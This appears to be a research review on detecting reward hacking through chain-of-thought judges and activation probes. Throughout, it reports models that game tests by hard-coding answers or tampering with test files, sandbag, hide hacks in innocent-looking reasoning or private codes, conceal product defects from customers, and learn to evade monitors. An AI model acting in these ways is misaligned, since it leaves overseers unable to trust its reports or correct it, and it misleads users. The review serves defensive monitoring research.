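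Under the model, an ideal reader of the output also never needs the CoT, because the prompt and output determine Y. Reasoning-dependent hacks exist because real monitors are not ideal. One sentence in a CoT may contain what an action-only monitor would have to work out from a hundred commands. The model doesn't cover properties that the output doesn't determine, such as whether a program failed the hidden test by mistake or by design.

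### Misreading the reasoning and misjudging it

A real judge does worse than the ideal reader. Anwar and colleagues treat its verdict as two steps, in which the judge predicts the policy's output from the CoT and then decides whether that output would be a hack. They call the error in the prediction the information gap and the error in the decision the elicitation error.

Suppose the palindrome model's CoT says only that the function should handle the known cases. A judge that takes this to mean empty strings and single letters has misread the policy, which is an information gap. A judge that correctly expects a program with the constants 5 and 3, but considers that a reasonable simplification, has made an elicitation error. The two errors add up:

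shortfall in accuracy ≤ √(2 × (information gap + elicitation error))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures each error. It is zero when the judge's probabilities match the true ones and grows as the two differ more.

Using a larger judge, giving it more time to reason, or improving its instructions mainly reduces elicitation error. The large improvement from giving Claude Sonnet a reference solution is consistent with this. The information gap shrinks when the judge can better predict the policy, for example after learning from samples of the policy's CoTs and outputs.

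The policy itself has no information gap, because the judge's task is to match the policy's own probabilities. Anwar and colleagues use this to explain an experiment by Stickland and Korbak, in which a model trained to reason in a private code was its own best monitor. The policy may still be a poor judge of cheating, so a developer could feed the CoT back to the policy, sample several outputs, and ask a different model whether they are hacks.

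Neither error includes cases where the reasoning contains no evidence of a hack. A judge that had studied the obfuscating coding policy could predict its outputs better, but it still couldn't distinguish hacks from honest runs described the same way.

### Reasoning that the model can't do without

Whether the evidence appears in the CoT depends partly on whether the model needs to write it down. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind develop this argument by distinguishing CoT as rationalisation, where the model could give the same answer without the text, from CoT as computation, where it could not. If the model needs the text, leaving out or disguising a step should make it less accurate.

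In one test, Emmons and colleagues planted hints to wrong answers in difficult science questions. Gemini models often followed a simple hint without mentioning it. When a hint took calculation to decode, the models chose the hinted answer only slightly more often than without a hint, and those that used the hint wrote out the calculation in their reasoning.

In another test, the model had to solve a science problem while making its reasoning look as if it belonged to a different science. *Claude, GPT, and Gemini All Struggle to Evade Monitors* (METR, 2025) repeated this test with two Claude models and GPT-4o, using 152 problems on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better with a CoT than when it answered immediately. As in the original study, the models couldn't evade the monitors without losing a lot of accuracy. Even GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model than those it was monitoring, had an average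 AUROC of 0.82, and o3 reached 0.94 as a monitor.

These results come from models that followed instructions to disguise their reasoning, and training may teach a model to disguise its reasoning better. METR also reused instructions that Google DeepMind had tuned for a Gemini model, which may have made the other models look worse at disguising their reasoning. When METR turned on the models' reasoning mode, the monitors caught nearly every attempt because the models began by stating their plan. METR warns that this might not hold for a model trained against a monitor. OpenAI found that 13 reasoning models followed instructions about how to write their CoTs no more than 15.4% of the time, but that might not hold for such a model either.

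Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks*, repeated the hint test on 11 newer models from six families. All of them silently followed simple hints more often than chance would explain. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. When the hints required calculation, the largest excess was 5 points. The test can't show whether the models were unable to decode those hints or chose not to use them.

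Dhoot and Hao also measured how much each model needed its CoT to decode different kinds of hint. Most models needed it to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. A safety argument that relies on a model needing its CoT therefore has to be made separately for each model. Even when the models could have decoded a hint without the CoT, they usually explained what they were doing, though Dhoot and Hao warn that training against a monitor could stop this.

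### Why simple shortcuts escape the argument

Whether a model needs to write out its chain of thought (CoT) depends on the step, and the step that reveals a hack may be an easy one, such as writing down a negative number. In the coding task, even honest work barely needs a CoT. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 69.4% of the problems on its first attempt with a CoT and 68.4% without one.

The mathematics of Anwar and colleagues makes the same point. The information that a CoT carries about the output splits into two parts:

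I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X)

The term I(Y;Z|X) measures the CoT's information about whether the run is a hack, and the other term measures its information about everything else in the output. If a policy needs its CoT to do the task, the total must be above zero, but all of that information could be about everything else. For example, a CoT might determine a program's variable names and structure without indicating whether the program searches for palindromes.

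*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that harder tasks consistently scored lower for monitorability, which it defines as how faithfully and informatively the CoT reflects the model's internal computation. A difficult task therefore doesn't guarantee a CoT that is easier to monitor. This doesn't contradict Emmons and colleagues, who tested whether models could hide reasoning they needed.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

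The ceiling depends on both the task and the policy that writes the CoTs, so training can raise or lower it. Ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes raises monitorability early in training, but *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that this effect depends strongly on the training data.

Anwar and colleagues tried to raise it deliberately by adding a reward for CoTs that predict the output. For each of the 16 attempts at a problem, the training program calculates how likely the output is after its own CoT, compared with its average likelihood after all 16 CoTs:

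Î = ln P(output | own CoT) − ln [average of P(output | CoT) over all 16 CoTs]

Suppose a short answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own CoT and 0.1 after each of the other 15. The average over all 16 is 0.144, so Î is ln(0.8/0.144), or about 1.7 nats. A policy that answers −1 regardless of its CoT gets an Î of zero, because the answer is equally likely after every CoT. The calculation needs no labels or judge. Anwar and colleagues divide Î by the length of the output, multiply it by a constant and cap the result, so that the policy can't earn unlimited reward from it.

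In their three training tasks, they added this mutual-information reward to the task reward and the judge's verdict. The last column below shows the accuracy of a judge that never flags anything.

| Task | Mutual-information reward | Runs that were hacks | Correct outputs | Judge accuracy | Accuracy of never flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | No | 72% | 25% | 28% | 28% |
| Coding | Yes | 12% | 71% | 89% | 88% |
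| Mathematics | No | 97% | 1% | 6% | 3% |
| Mathematics | Yes | 1% | 19% | 94% | 99% |
| Lean | No | 98% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Lean | Yes | 26% | 23% | 51% | 74% |

The reward greatly reduced hacking in all three tasks. In coding and mathematics, it did nearly as well as a reward that used the true labels to favour CoTs that led the judge to the right verdict.

The figures show that the policies hacked less, but the rise in judge accuracy doesn't show that the judge caught more of the remaining hacks. In coding, the judge was right on 89% of runs, but a judge that flagged nothing would have been right on 88%. In Lean, the judge was wrong on about 49% of runs and only 26% were hacks, so it must have wrongly flagged at least three in ten of the runs without hacks.

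In mathematics, the mutual-information reward probably kept the policy from finding the silent hack rather than removing the incentive to use it. This reward was capped at 0.1, so a policy that switched to always answering −1 would lose at most that much. If the task reward is 1, as in coding, the switch would raise the average task reward from about 0.2 to 1, so a silent hack that satisfied the judge would still have increased the total reward. Consistent with this, one run with slightly different reward scaling began to hack more after about 750 steps.

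A policy could also try to earn the reward by copying its output into the CoT. In Lean, 53% of CoTs contained the complete final answer, compared with none after training on the hidden check. When Anwar and colleagues deleted the copied text, the judge's accuracy changed by less than two points in every task, so copying doesn't explain the results. In many Lean runs, the policy drafted the theorem in its CoT before giving a final version.

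Private codes are a more serious weakness. The reward uses the policy's own probabilities, so a code that only the policy can read still earns it, as happened in the failed arithmetic run. The reward supplies missing information but doesn't close the information gap. Anwar and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, calculating the probabilities with another model, such as the judge, so that a code this model can't read wouldn't earn the reward.

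### Repairing a model that already hides its hacks

*Monitorability Is Trainable*, the follow-up study by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), measured catch rates directly. It took a coding policy that had already learned to hide its hacks and trained it further with the mutual-information reward, without a task reward or a judge.

The study changed the method in two ways. It limited the reward for CoTs that were already among the most informative in their group, so that training concentrated on the others. It also penalised changes in what the policy outputs after a given CoT, so that the policy had to write different CoTs to earn the reward instead of giving its old ones new private meanings.

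The researchers tested each policy four times on each of 192 new problems. The judge was the same small Qwen model throughout, and it read only the CoT.

| Policy | Runs that were hacks | Correct programs | Catch rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscating policy before repair | 86% | 11% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Repaired with the constraint | 27% | 49% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Repaired without the constraint | 11% | 21% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
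| Trained only to write longer CoTs | 64% | 27% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

Before the policy was repaired, the judge flagged hacks less often than honest runs. Afterwards, the same judge caught more than a third of the hacks with only slightly more false alarms. The control with longer CoTs wrote about as much text as the repaired policy, so the extra length explains little of the improvement.

The repair without the constraint had the higher catch rate and left fewer undetected hacks, about 5% of all runs, compared with 17% with the constraint and 85% before repair. But it damaged the policy, and about 69% of the resulting programs failed even the visible tests, compared with 25% with the constraint. Some of the judge's false alarms on this policy may have been failed hacks. In a related run, the judge flagged many CoTs that openly planned to hard-code answers, but the programs didn't work and so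 didn't count as hacks.

After the repair, the CoTs were more informative about the same kind of hack, so the higher catch rate doesn't simply reflect easier hacks. Programs that test for one of the visible inputs and return a stored answer made up 97% of the original policy's hacks. The judge caught 1.4% of these before the repair and 42% after it. On problems where both policies hacked, the catch rate after the repair was 38%, almost the same as the overall figure. On one problem, both policies stored the answers for the two visible tests, but only the repaired policy wrote in its CoT that the program would handle nothing else.

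The new CoTs also explain most of the increase in correct programs. When the researchers had the original policy write code from them, it solved 48% of the problems, compared with 12% from its own CoTs. The repaired policy also solved 48% from the same new CoTs. So the original policy could already write honest programs when given reasoning that led to them.

The judge still missed most hacks, and its catch rate varied considerably across the five repaired policies, with a standard error of 7 points. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the improvement would survive further training or deliberate evasion. Training against the judge again would restore the incentive that caused the problem.

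They also repaired a version of GPT-OSS-120B that had learned to conceal product defects from customers after training on documents about monitoring, following the method of Haskins and colleagues. After the repair, the model denied a defect in 25% of relevant runs, down from 56%, and the monitor caught 93% of the denials, up from 40%. Training the model to write longer CoTs left the catch rate at 39%.

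In a third experiment, they repaired a model trained to keep its CoTs short. On science questions, the repair recovered 56% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. This result is harder to interpret because the measure combined a language model's ratings of legibility and coverage, and coverage had also risen in two of the policies trained against the judge.

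## Do activation probes still detect the hidden behaviour?

The upper limit that Anwar and colleagues derived for judges also applies to probes on the reasoning. While a model reasons, its weights, the prompt and the text so far determine its activations. An ideal reader who knew exactly how the model behaves could therefore predict a hack from the text at least as well as any probe.

A probe can still provide information that a real judge lacks. If the palindrome policy hard-codes its answers after nearly every clean description of a general method, a judge can't learn this from one description. A probe might detect it, because the activations come from the same weights that will write the program. Activations from the answer can add more information because they also depend on the program.

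### Fitting a probe step by step

To build a probe for the palindrome model, researchers run the model on many problems and save the activations at one layer for every reasoning token. In Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, each token gives a list of 4,096 numbers per layer. The hidden check labels each run as a hack or an honest solve. The researchers average the lists over the reasoning tokens, which leaves one list per run, h̄. They then fit the weights u and the constant b in

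s = σ(u · h̄ + b)

by making this loss as small as possible:

loss = − Σ ln s (over hacks) − Σ ln(1 − s) (over honest runs) + a penalty on large weights

Suppose the model had only two numbers per token, and the averages for four runs were as follows.

| Run | First number | Second number | u · h̄ + b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Honest | 3 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Hack | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
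| Hack | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.88 |

Neither number separates the hacks from the honest runs on its own, but in the hacks the first number is larger than the second. With a suitable penalty, the fit gives u = (2, −2) and b = 0. With all weights at zero, every run would score 0.5 and add 0.69 to the loss, whereas after fitting each run adds 0.13.

A new run might have three reasoning tokens with activations (2, 2), (5, 1) and (2, 3). Their average is (3, 2), which gives a score of 0.88. If 5% of other honest solves score above 0.6, the researchers set the threshold at 0.6 and flag the run.

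A real probe has so many weights that it must be tested on runs it wasn't trained on. With 4,096 weights, it can perfectly separate almost any set of 4,000 runs, even if the labels are random.

### The most direct test

*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, comes closest to answering this question. Its linear probes on reasoning tokens still had a high detection rate after open models had learned to evade the judge.

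The paper's abstract doesn't give that catch rate or a false-positive rate. It also doesn't name the models or layers, or say whether the researchers fitted the probes before or after the models learned to hide their hacks. Largest Island has no honest solves on which to measure false alarms. The result is good evidence that information about the hack remained in the activations, but weaker evidence that a developer could have used the probe as a working detector.

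The study also found that hacking increased the distance between the activations of the reasoning and those of the answer. This is plausible for a model that describes a palindrome search and then writes two constants. A probe fitted on answer tokens may therefore work poorly on reasoning tokens, so the two positions need separate tests. The distance might also help flag hacks without labelled examples, but it could increase in honest runs too, for example when a model changes its plan.

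### Probes on a coding agent

In *HackTrace*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested probes in much more detail, though mostly on an agent that had no reason to hide its hacks. They had Qwen3-8B solve programming-contest problems in up to three turns, with feedback from a visible test file. The agent could edit the test file in one version and only read it in the other. The instructions permitted shortcuts, and about a fifth of the 173,561 runs contained one.

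Honest and hacking runs had the same instructions, so the probe couldn't score well by recognising an instruction to cheat. Jiang and colleagues also compared hacks only with other runs on the same problem, so the probe couldn't raise its score by recognising problems on which agents often cheat. They then averaged the AUROC over 239 problems held out from fitting.

| Detector | What it reads | AUROC, editable tests | AUROC, read-only tests | Added time |
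|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B as a judge | Problem and final files | 0.672 | 0.995 | 36 ms |
| Classifier on 22 features of the files | Final files | 0.991 | 0.973 | 1 ms |
| Activation probe | Activations from the last turn | 0.981 | 0.997 | 3 ms |
| Activation probes and file features | Both | 0.996 | 0.999 | 8 ms |

With one threshold for all problems, set to flag 1% of honest runs, the activation probe caught 92% of shortcuts and the Qwen judge caught 68%. The judge did especially badly on test tampering. But the Qwen judge was a small model that answered yes or no without reasoning, while GPT-5.4, a much stronger judge, supplied the labels, so the comparison doesn't show how the probe would do against a stronger judge. The classifier on file features did about as well as the probe, so most of these shortcuts were visible in the files.

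Jiang and colleagues also tested the read-only version without the permission to take shortcuts. The share of runs with a shortcut fell from 22% to 0.9% (37 runs). With its threshold unchanged, the probe caught 27 of the 37 and flagged 0.1% of the honest runs. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the probe had not just learned a feature specific to the permissive instructions.

One of their training experiments comes closer to obfuscation. They penalized the agent during training using a text classifier based on word frequencies, and the agent learned to evade it. By step 240, the classifier's AUROC on the agent's passing solutions had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14. In the second half of training, the classifier scored 339 of 344 shortcuts below 0.5. An activation probe whose score was not used in this training flagged 96% of the same shortcuts.

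This is the clearest figure available for a probe held out from training against a text monitor. However, most of the shortcuts came from a few training runs, so the 95% interval for the probe's AUROC is 0.85 to 1.00. The disguise was also shallow. A simple classifier that looked for the visible test values in the code still flagged 89% of the shortcuts, and the text that changed was mainly code comments rather than a separate CoT.

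### Labels decide what the probe learns

GPT-5.4 labelled the runs by comparing the original and final files and reviewing the program's results on the visible tests and twelve hidden ones. A human annotator, with help from a language model, agreed with the labels on 97% of a sample of 305 runs.

These labels count failed attempts to cheat as hacks, but Anwar and colleagues' hidden-check rule does not. Under that rule, an agent that tried to cheat by deleting one failing test but then failed another would count as a non-hack.

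Jiang and colleagues fitted the same probes under both definitions and measured how well each ranked attempted shortcuts above other runs. On problems with editable tests, their best single probe had an AUROC of 0.98 when fitted on all attempts and 0.65 when fitted only on successful ones. For a simpler set of probes, the AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.30, meaning that they usually scored attempted shortcuts lower than honest work. These probes had partly learned to recognise runs that would pass the visible tests, but this didn't explain the whole reversal. On read-only problems, the choice of labels mattered much less.

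Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, labelled models instead of runs. They fine-tuned two versions each of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3-7B, one on ordinary instructions and one on examples of reward hacking, then fitted a probe to tell which version had produced an activation. This needs no judge or hidden check, but the probe can also use any differences in tone, length or subject matter between the two versions.

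Their probe applies sparse autoencoders to the activations of the last four layers. A sparse autoencoder represents an activation as a combination of a few features from a dictionary, which here has 8,000, and many of these features correspond to concepts people can recognise. A linear classifier turns the features into a probability for each token and layer. The monitor averages these probabilities over the four layers and over all tokens in the reasoning, or in the answer if there is no reasoning. It flags the run if the average is at least 0.5.

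Wilhelm and colleagues tested the probe on models they had not used to fit it, which were fine-tuned with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward-hacking examples. The probe's average score rose with the share of reward-hacking examples, though less steadily for Qwen. They also compared the probe's verdicts with GPT-4o's on answers without a CoT, and F1 for these models was between 0.76 and 0.95.

Those figures are hard to interpret. The study treated the verdicts of GPT-4o, the text judge, as correct, so it counted every disagreement against the probe and couldn't show the probe catching a hack that GPT-4o had missed. F1 also depends on how common hacks are. If 90% of answers were hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would score 0.95. The study didn't train any model against a judge, so it is stronger evidence that probes detect reward-hacking models than that they detect obfuscated reasoning.

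### When the signal appears

A probe can produce a score at every token, so it could flag hidden behaviour before the model finishes its turn. Jiang and colleagues applied their probe to unfinished last turns without refitting it. The table gives the AUROC by how much of the turn the probe had read.

| Share of last turn | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editable tests | 0.887 | 0.896 | 0.940 | 0.950 | 0.975 | 0.981 |
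| Read-only tests | 0.623 | 0.716 | 0.873 | 0.946 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

The probe's signal is weak at first when the tests are read-only and improves as the agent writes the program, but it is strong from the start when the agent can edit the tests. This may be because the agent has already changed the tests in earlier turns, which it can still see. Jiang and colleagues did not mark where each shortcut began, so the figures don't show that the probe can warn of a shortcut before the agent takes it.

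The timing also depends on the model. Wilhelm and colleagues found that the probe's score was high early in Llama's reasoning and then declined, while in Qwen's it rose towards the end. In Falcon's, it rose late if the model had seen few reward-hacking examples in training and was more even if it had seen many. These patterns held for CoTs of 64 to 512 tokens. A probe that read only the opening of the CoT would catch the high early scores in Llama but miss much of the signal in Qwen.

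Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that a probe could identify DeepSeek-R1's and GPT-OSS-120B's final answers to exam questions much earlier in the CoT than a text monitor could. The comparison did not cover hacks. The difference was greatest for easy questions that tested recall. On hard questions with several steps, the models seemed to be working out the answer as they wrote. Hard-coding two constants is also an easy step, so a model might settle on it long before there is any sign of it in the CoT.

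### Which layers and which tokens

Probe builders differ on which layer to read. Jiang and colleagues used layers 18 and 24 of Qwen3-8B's 36 for their best single probe, while Wilhelm and colleagues used the last four layers of each model. Choosing by validation score can be unreliable. Jiang and colleagues also combined simple probes from 22 layers, ranking them by their performance on fitting problems held back for validation. On those problems, the best six together had an AUROC of 0.9984 and all 88 had 0.9988, so selecting by validation score meant using all 88. On the test problems, the best six did better, with an AUROC of 0.985 compared with 0.974 for all 88.

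A probe can also read the activations at a token that researchers add after the run. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) appends a question about whether the model responded truthfully, fills in the answer "Yes", and reads the activations at that word. Researchers can fit such a probe on simple true and false statements, without labelled hacks. Jiang and colleagues fitted a version on their own labels and got an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.987 for their probe on the original activations. The new version took about ten times as long because the model had to process the extra text.

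When a probe reads many tokens, how it combines them can matter more than which layer it reads. In the two-number example, a CoT might have 40 tokens, one with activations (5, 1) and 39 in which the two numbers are equal. Averaged over all 40 tokens, the difference is only 0.1, so the run scores 0.55 and falls below the threshold of 0.6, although the (5, 1) token alone would score above 0.99.

Using only the highest-scoring token solves this problem but makes false alarms more likely in long runs. If each token in an honest run independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing the threshold, a run of 10,000 tokens would trigger a false alarm 63% of the time.

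An attention probe is a compromise. It learns a second list of weights, q, that decides how much each token counts:

score = Σ aₜ (v · hₜ), where aₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σⱼ exp(q · hⱼ)

Here hₜ is the activation at token t, v plays the part of u, and the shares aₜ add up to 1.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared these methods at Google DeepMind on a different task, detecting prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens.

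| How the probe combines tokens | Long attack prompts missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention weights | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest attention-weighted average over any 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The standard probe, which takes a plain average, missed nearly every attack in a long prompt. It could also miss a hack that takes up a few sentences of a very long CoT, although Kramár and colleagues did not test hacks.

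In Jiang and colleagues' work, the last turn had at most 600 tokens, and the methods differed much less. Reading only the last token gave an AUROC of 0.971, and averaging the eight highest-scoring tokens gave 0.987. The differences grew when the hacks were unlike those in the fitting set. Jiang and colleagues fitted probes only on runs with editable tests, then applied them to runs with read-only tests, where the agent has to cheat in the program itself. The top-eight probe scored 0.959, the attention probe 0.671 and the last-token probe 0.592. In another coding environment, the attention probe did better than the top-eight probe, scoring 0.917 against 0.634. A developer can't assume that the best design in one environment will be best in another.

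It is also unclear whether sparse autoencoders help. Wilhelm and colleagues report no comparison with a probe on the raw activations. *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, by Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, tests linear, attention and sparse-autoencoder probes on nine CoT-analysis tasks. On data unlike the data they were fitted on, the probes often did better than a prompted GPT-5.2, but so did a classifier that counted words. Part of the probes' advantage may therefore come from learning from labelled examples, as the word-counting classifier also did.

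### Fitting before or after the model learns to hide

A developer could fit a probe early in training, while the model's text still reveals its hacks and an ordinary text judge can label them. But the probe may learn to detect the disclosure instead of the hack, and later training may change the activations it relies on. *The Obfuscation Atlas* found that reinforcement learning shifts a model's internal representations even without a penalty from a probe. Jiang and colleagues showed that such shifts don't always make a probe ineffective. In their experiment, which covered 240 training steps and one small model, a probe that the agent had not trained against flagged 96% of shortcuts.

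Fitting the probe after the model has learned to obfuscate avoids relying on outdated activations, but the labels must then come from something other than the CoT, such as a hidden test. Such a test already detects the hack, so the probe is useful mainly on tasks without one. Whether it works on those tasks depends on how similar their hacks are to the ones it was fitted on. When Jiang and colleagues left hard-coding out of the fitting set, the probe still detected it with an AUROC of 0.99, but when they left out test tampering, the AUROC for tampering fell from 0.97 to 0.76.

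Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not*, tried to detect hidden behaviour without labelled hacks. They trained a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters to use hints in multiple-choice questions while writing plausible reasoning that never mentioned them. Its accuracy was 98% with hints and 38% without. They then took feature dictionaries that other researchers had fitted to the original model and looked for activations that these could no longer reconstruct, a sign of new computation. Most of the new computation was in layers 20 to 23. The part specific to the hints was about a tenth of the total change, and the method could not separate it from harmless changes in format. The method can therefore show where training has altered a model, but not whether the model has learned to hide something.

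### What a developer needs to run one

A probe needs access to the model's activations. The company that runs the model has that access, as does anyone running an open model on their own hardware, but a customer who receives only text does not. Fitting a probe also usually requires labelled examples of hacks. Wong and colleagues fitted one probe on outputs from three training runs with no monitor, in which the model was free to learn the hack. They fitted another on data from outside the environment, which avoids collecting labelled hacks there but gives the probe no examples of the actual loophole.

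Running the probe adds very little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, scoring a whole turn took about 3 milliseconds, compared with 25 milliseconds for the model to write a single token. Their probe stores two layers of activations for up to 600 tokens, which takes about 10 megabytes per run. Storing them the same way for a CoT of 60,000 tokens would take about a gigabyte, so a probe on a long-running agent would need to keep only running totals or the highest scores.

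Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes did about as well as classifiers built on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They got a lower error rate by letting the probe decide the clear cases and sending the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. For obfuscated reasoning, a reference solution or a direct test of the work would be a better second stage than another judge reading the same innocent-looking CoT.

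## Does a probe know more than the text shows?

While a model writes, its activations carry information about the text so far and about what comes next. Suppose the palindrome model openly writes that the tests require only 5 and 3. A probe might give this run a high score because it responds to the plan to hard-code the answers or just to the words. Both kinds of probe would do well on such runs, but only the one that responds to the plan would still work once the model had learned to leave the words out.

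A high AUROC doesn't show whether a probe detects anything beyond telling words in the text. To find out, researchers can remove those words, test the probe on models that never write them, or check whether a simple word count does just as well.

### Taking away the telling words

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, applied the first two tests to probes for sandbagging, bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Filtering out tokens that gave the behaviour away, such as those in system prompts or the CoT, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

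They also trained model organisms, which are models that researchers give a trait in order to study it. These models carried out the behaviour but never mentioned it.

| Behaviour | AUROC with telling text present | AUROC on models that never mention the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Sandbagging | 0.89 | 0.51 |

The sandbagging probe did no better than chance on these models, although a developer who had seen only the 0.89 result would have expected it to be useful.

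Neither test isolates the words perfectly. Filtering may remove too little, because later activations still carry information about earlier text. Ivanova and colleagues warn that a probe can use this information when researchers hide the beginning of a CoT. Filtering may also remove too much, if the model represents its plan most strongly in the passage where it writes the plan down. The problem with model organisms is that a model fine-tuned to give worse answers may produce them without any internal state that marks them as deliberately bad, so a probe would have nothing to detect.

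Probes for harmful requests can depend on vocabulary even more heavily. In *The Illusion of Intent*, the AUROC of probes for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed the most predictive words. A probe with no evidence left would score about 0.5. A score below 0.10 means that the probes usually ranked harmless prompts above malicious ones, so the edited prompts still contained cues, which the probes associated with the wrong class.

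*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found a weaker dependence. Its probes clearly did better than the words alone on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. On an independent set of prompts, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that only sounded harmful. Both studies tested probes on user requests, so they show how readily a probe learns vocabulary but not how well it detects obfuscated reasoning.

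A probe can also respond to the format of a text. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* examined probes that seemed to detect whether a model knew it was being tested. The probes responded overwhelmingly to the standard layout of benchmark questions and failed on free-form prompts.

### Counting words as a baseline

A word-frequency classifier, often called TF-IDF after its weighting formula, counts the words in a text and gives more weight to those that are rare in the collection. It then uses labelled examples to fit a linear model that predicts the label from these weighted counts. It ignores word order and does not use the language model's activations. If it does as well as a probe, the probe's score is not evidence that the activations contain information missing from the text.

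A fair comparison requires training both detectors on the same examples. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), which studies when a recruited agent gives in, fitted its word counter and its probe on the same labelled calls. It compared each call only with others from the same scenario and round, so a detector that recognised only the scenario would score exactly 0.5.

Sometimes an even simpler check is enough. In *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters learned to copy a wrong number from the prompt because a faulty grader accepted it. A probe detected the copying with an AUROC of 0.998, but the size of the answer alone gave 0.98, and checking whether the answer matched the number in the prompt identified every case. Before the model had written anything, the probe's AUROC was 0.565. When the grader also required written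 steps, the model learned to do the arithmetic honestly, so the experiment never produced a disguised hack, the kind of case where a probe would be most useful. The paper tested only this model, with single training runs.

### The nine-task benchmark

Ivanova and colleagues compared probes, word counters and judges more broadly, on nine tasks. These include detecting whether a model is about to stop reasoning, whether a hint changed its answer, and whether a CoT is unusually long for its prompt. Most labels come from running the model many times. For the stopping task, they continued each unfinished CoT 50 times and kept only cases where at least 45 continuations agreed. They tested the detectors on the kind of data used for training and on a different kind.

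On six of the nine tasks, the best probe or word counter did better than the best GPT-5.2 judge. The stopping task had one of the largest gaps. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.90 on problems unlike its training data, while the judges did worse than random guessing. The judges predicted that the model was about to stop in at least 93% of these cases, although it did so in only half.

This shows that a judge can miss something a trained detector finds, but the stopping task has little to do with concealment. Two other tasks are closer to obfuscated reasoning because the goal is to detect whether outside pressure changed an answer. In one, the prompt includes a hint that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer. That answer is always correct, so a judge can't succeed just by spotting mistakes. The table gives g-mean², adjusted for answers that the model would have given without the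 hint.

| Detector | Familiar kind of question | New kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 judge without examples | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Attention probe | 0.60 | 0.67 |

A probe that relied on something more general than vocabulary would produce this pattern. But the new set has only 20 questions, and the result was different in the other task, where the prompt contained the user's opinion instead of the professor's. In that task, probes and judges both fell to chance on a new kind of question, and the word counter's performance dropped the least.

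The second task also had a shortcut. The model was usually less certain of its answer when it gave in to the user, and a detector that used only this uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.83 on the new questions. A probe that scored well could therefore have learned to detect the model's uncertainty rather than whether it had given in.

The probes and word counters also had far more labelled examples to learn from, over 46,000 in the stopping task, while the judges had only a handful or none.

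### Measuring what internal access adds

Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025), in *Benchmarking deception probes via black-to-white performance boosts*, proposed a measure of what internal access adds. A white-box monitor reads activations and a black-box monitor doesn't. The boost is the difference in performance:

boost = score with activations − score without them

Shiromani and Richter use the verdict a model states when asked as the second score. If a model's verdicts have an AUROC of 0.70 and a probe on the same model has 0.90, the boost is 0.20. But the probe has usually been trained on labelled examples, while the model gives its verdict without that training, so the boost includes the benefit of the examples as well as the activations.

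Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, separated the two. They gave Qwen and Gemma models moral dilemmas, with a hint from the user about the answer. The models answered with a single letter and wrote no CoT. A monitor then had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

The monitor was a small set of extra weights that switched on after the model had answered and could use all of the model's stored activations. Oldfield and colleagues first checked that such a monitor could detect information that was not in the text. They added a random vector to the activations, with either a positive or negative sign, and the monitor learned to report the sign.

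They then trained the same kind of monitor on activations from altered versions of each conversation. In one version, they paraphrased the prompt. In another, they kept every word but put the whole conversation into a single message. In a third, they added a system prompt saying that the conversation was a replay. The labels still described what the model had done in the original conversation.

On Qwen3-14B, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.96 with the original activations, 0.95 with either word-for-word version and 0.88 with the paraphrase. Across all models and tasks, using the original activations improved AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best altered version. So most of what the monitor used was also available when the same model read the same words in a different setting.

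The choice of comparison can make a large boost disappear, as it also does in the coding experiments of Jiang and colleagues:

| Experiment | Activation monitor | Untrained verdict | Boost over verdict | Best trained comparison | Boost over comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, editable tests | 0.981 | 0.672 | 0.31 | 0.991 (features of the files) | −0.01 |
| Oldfield and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.95 (same words, altered setting) | 0.01 |

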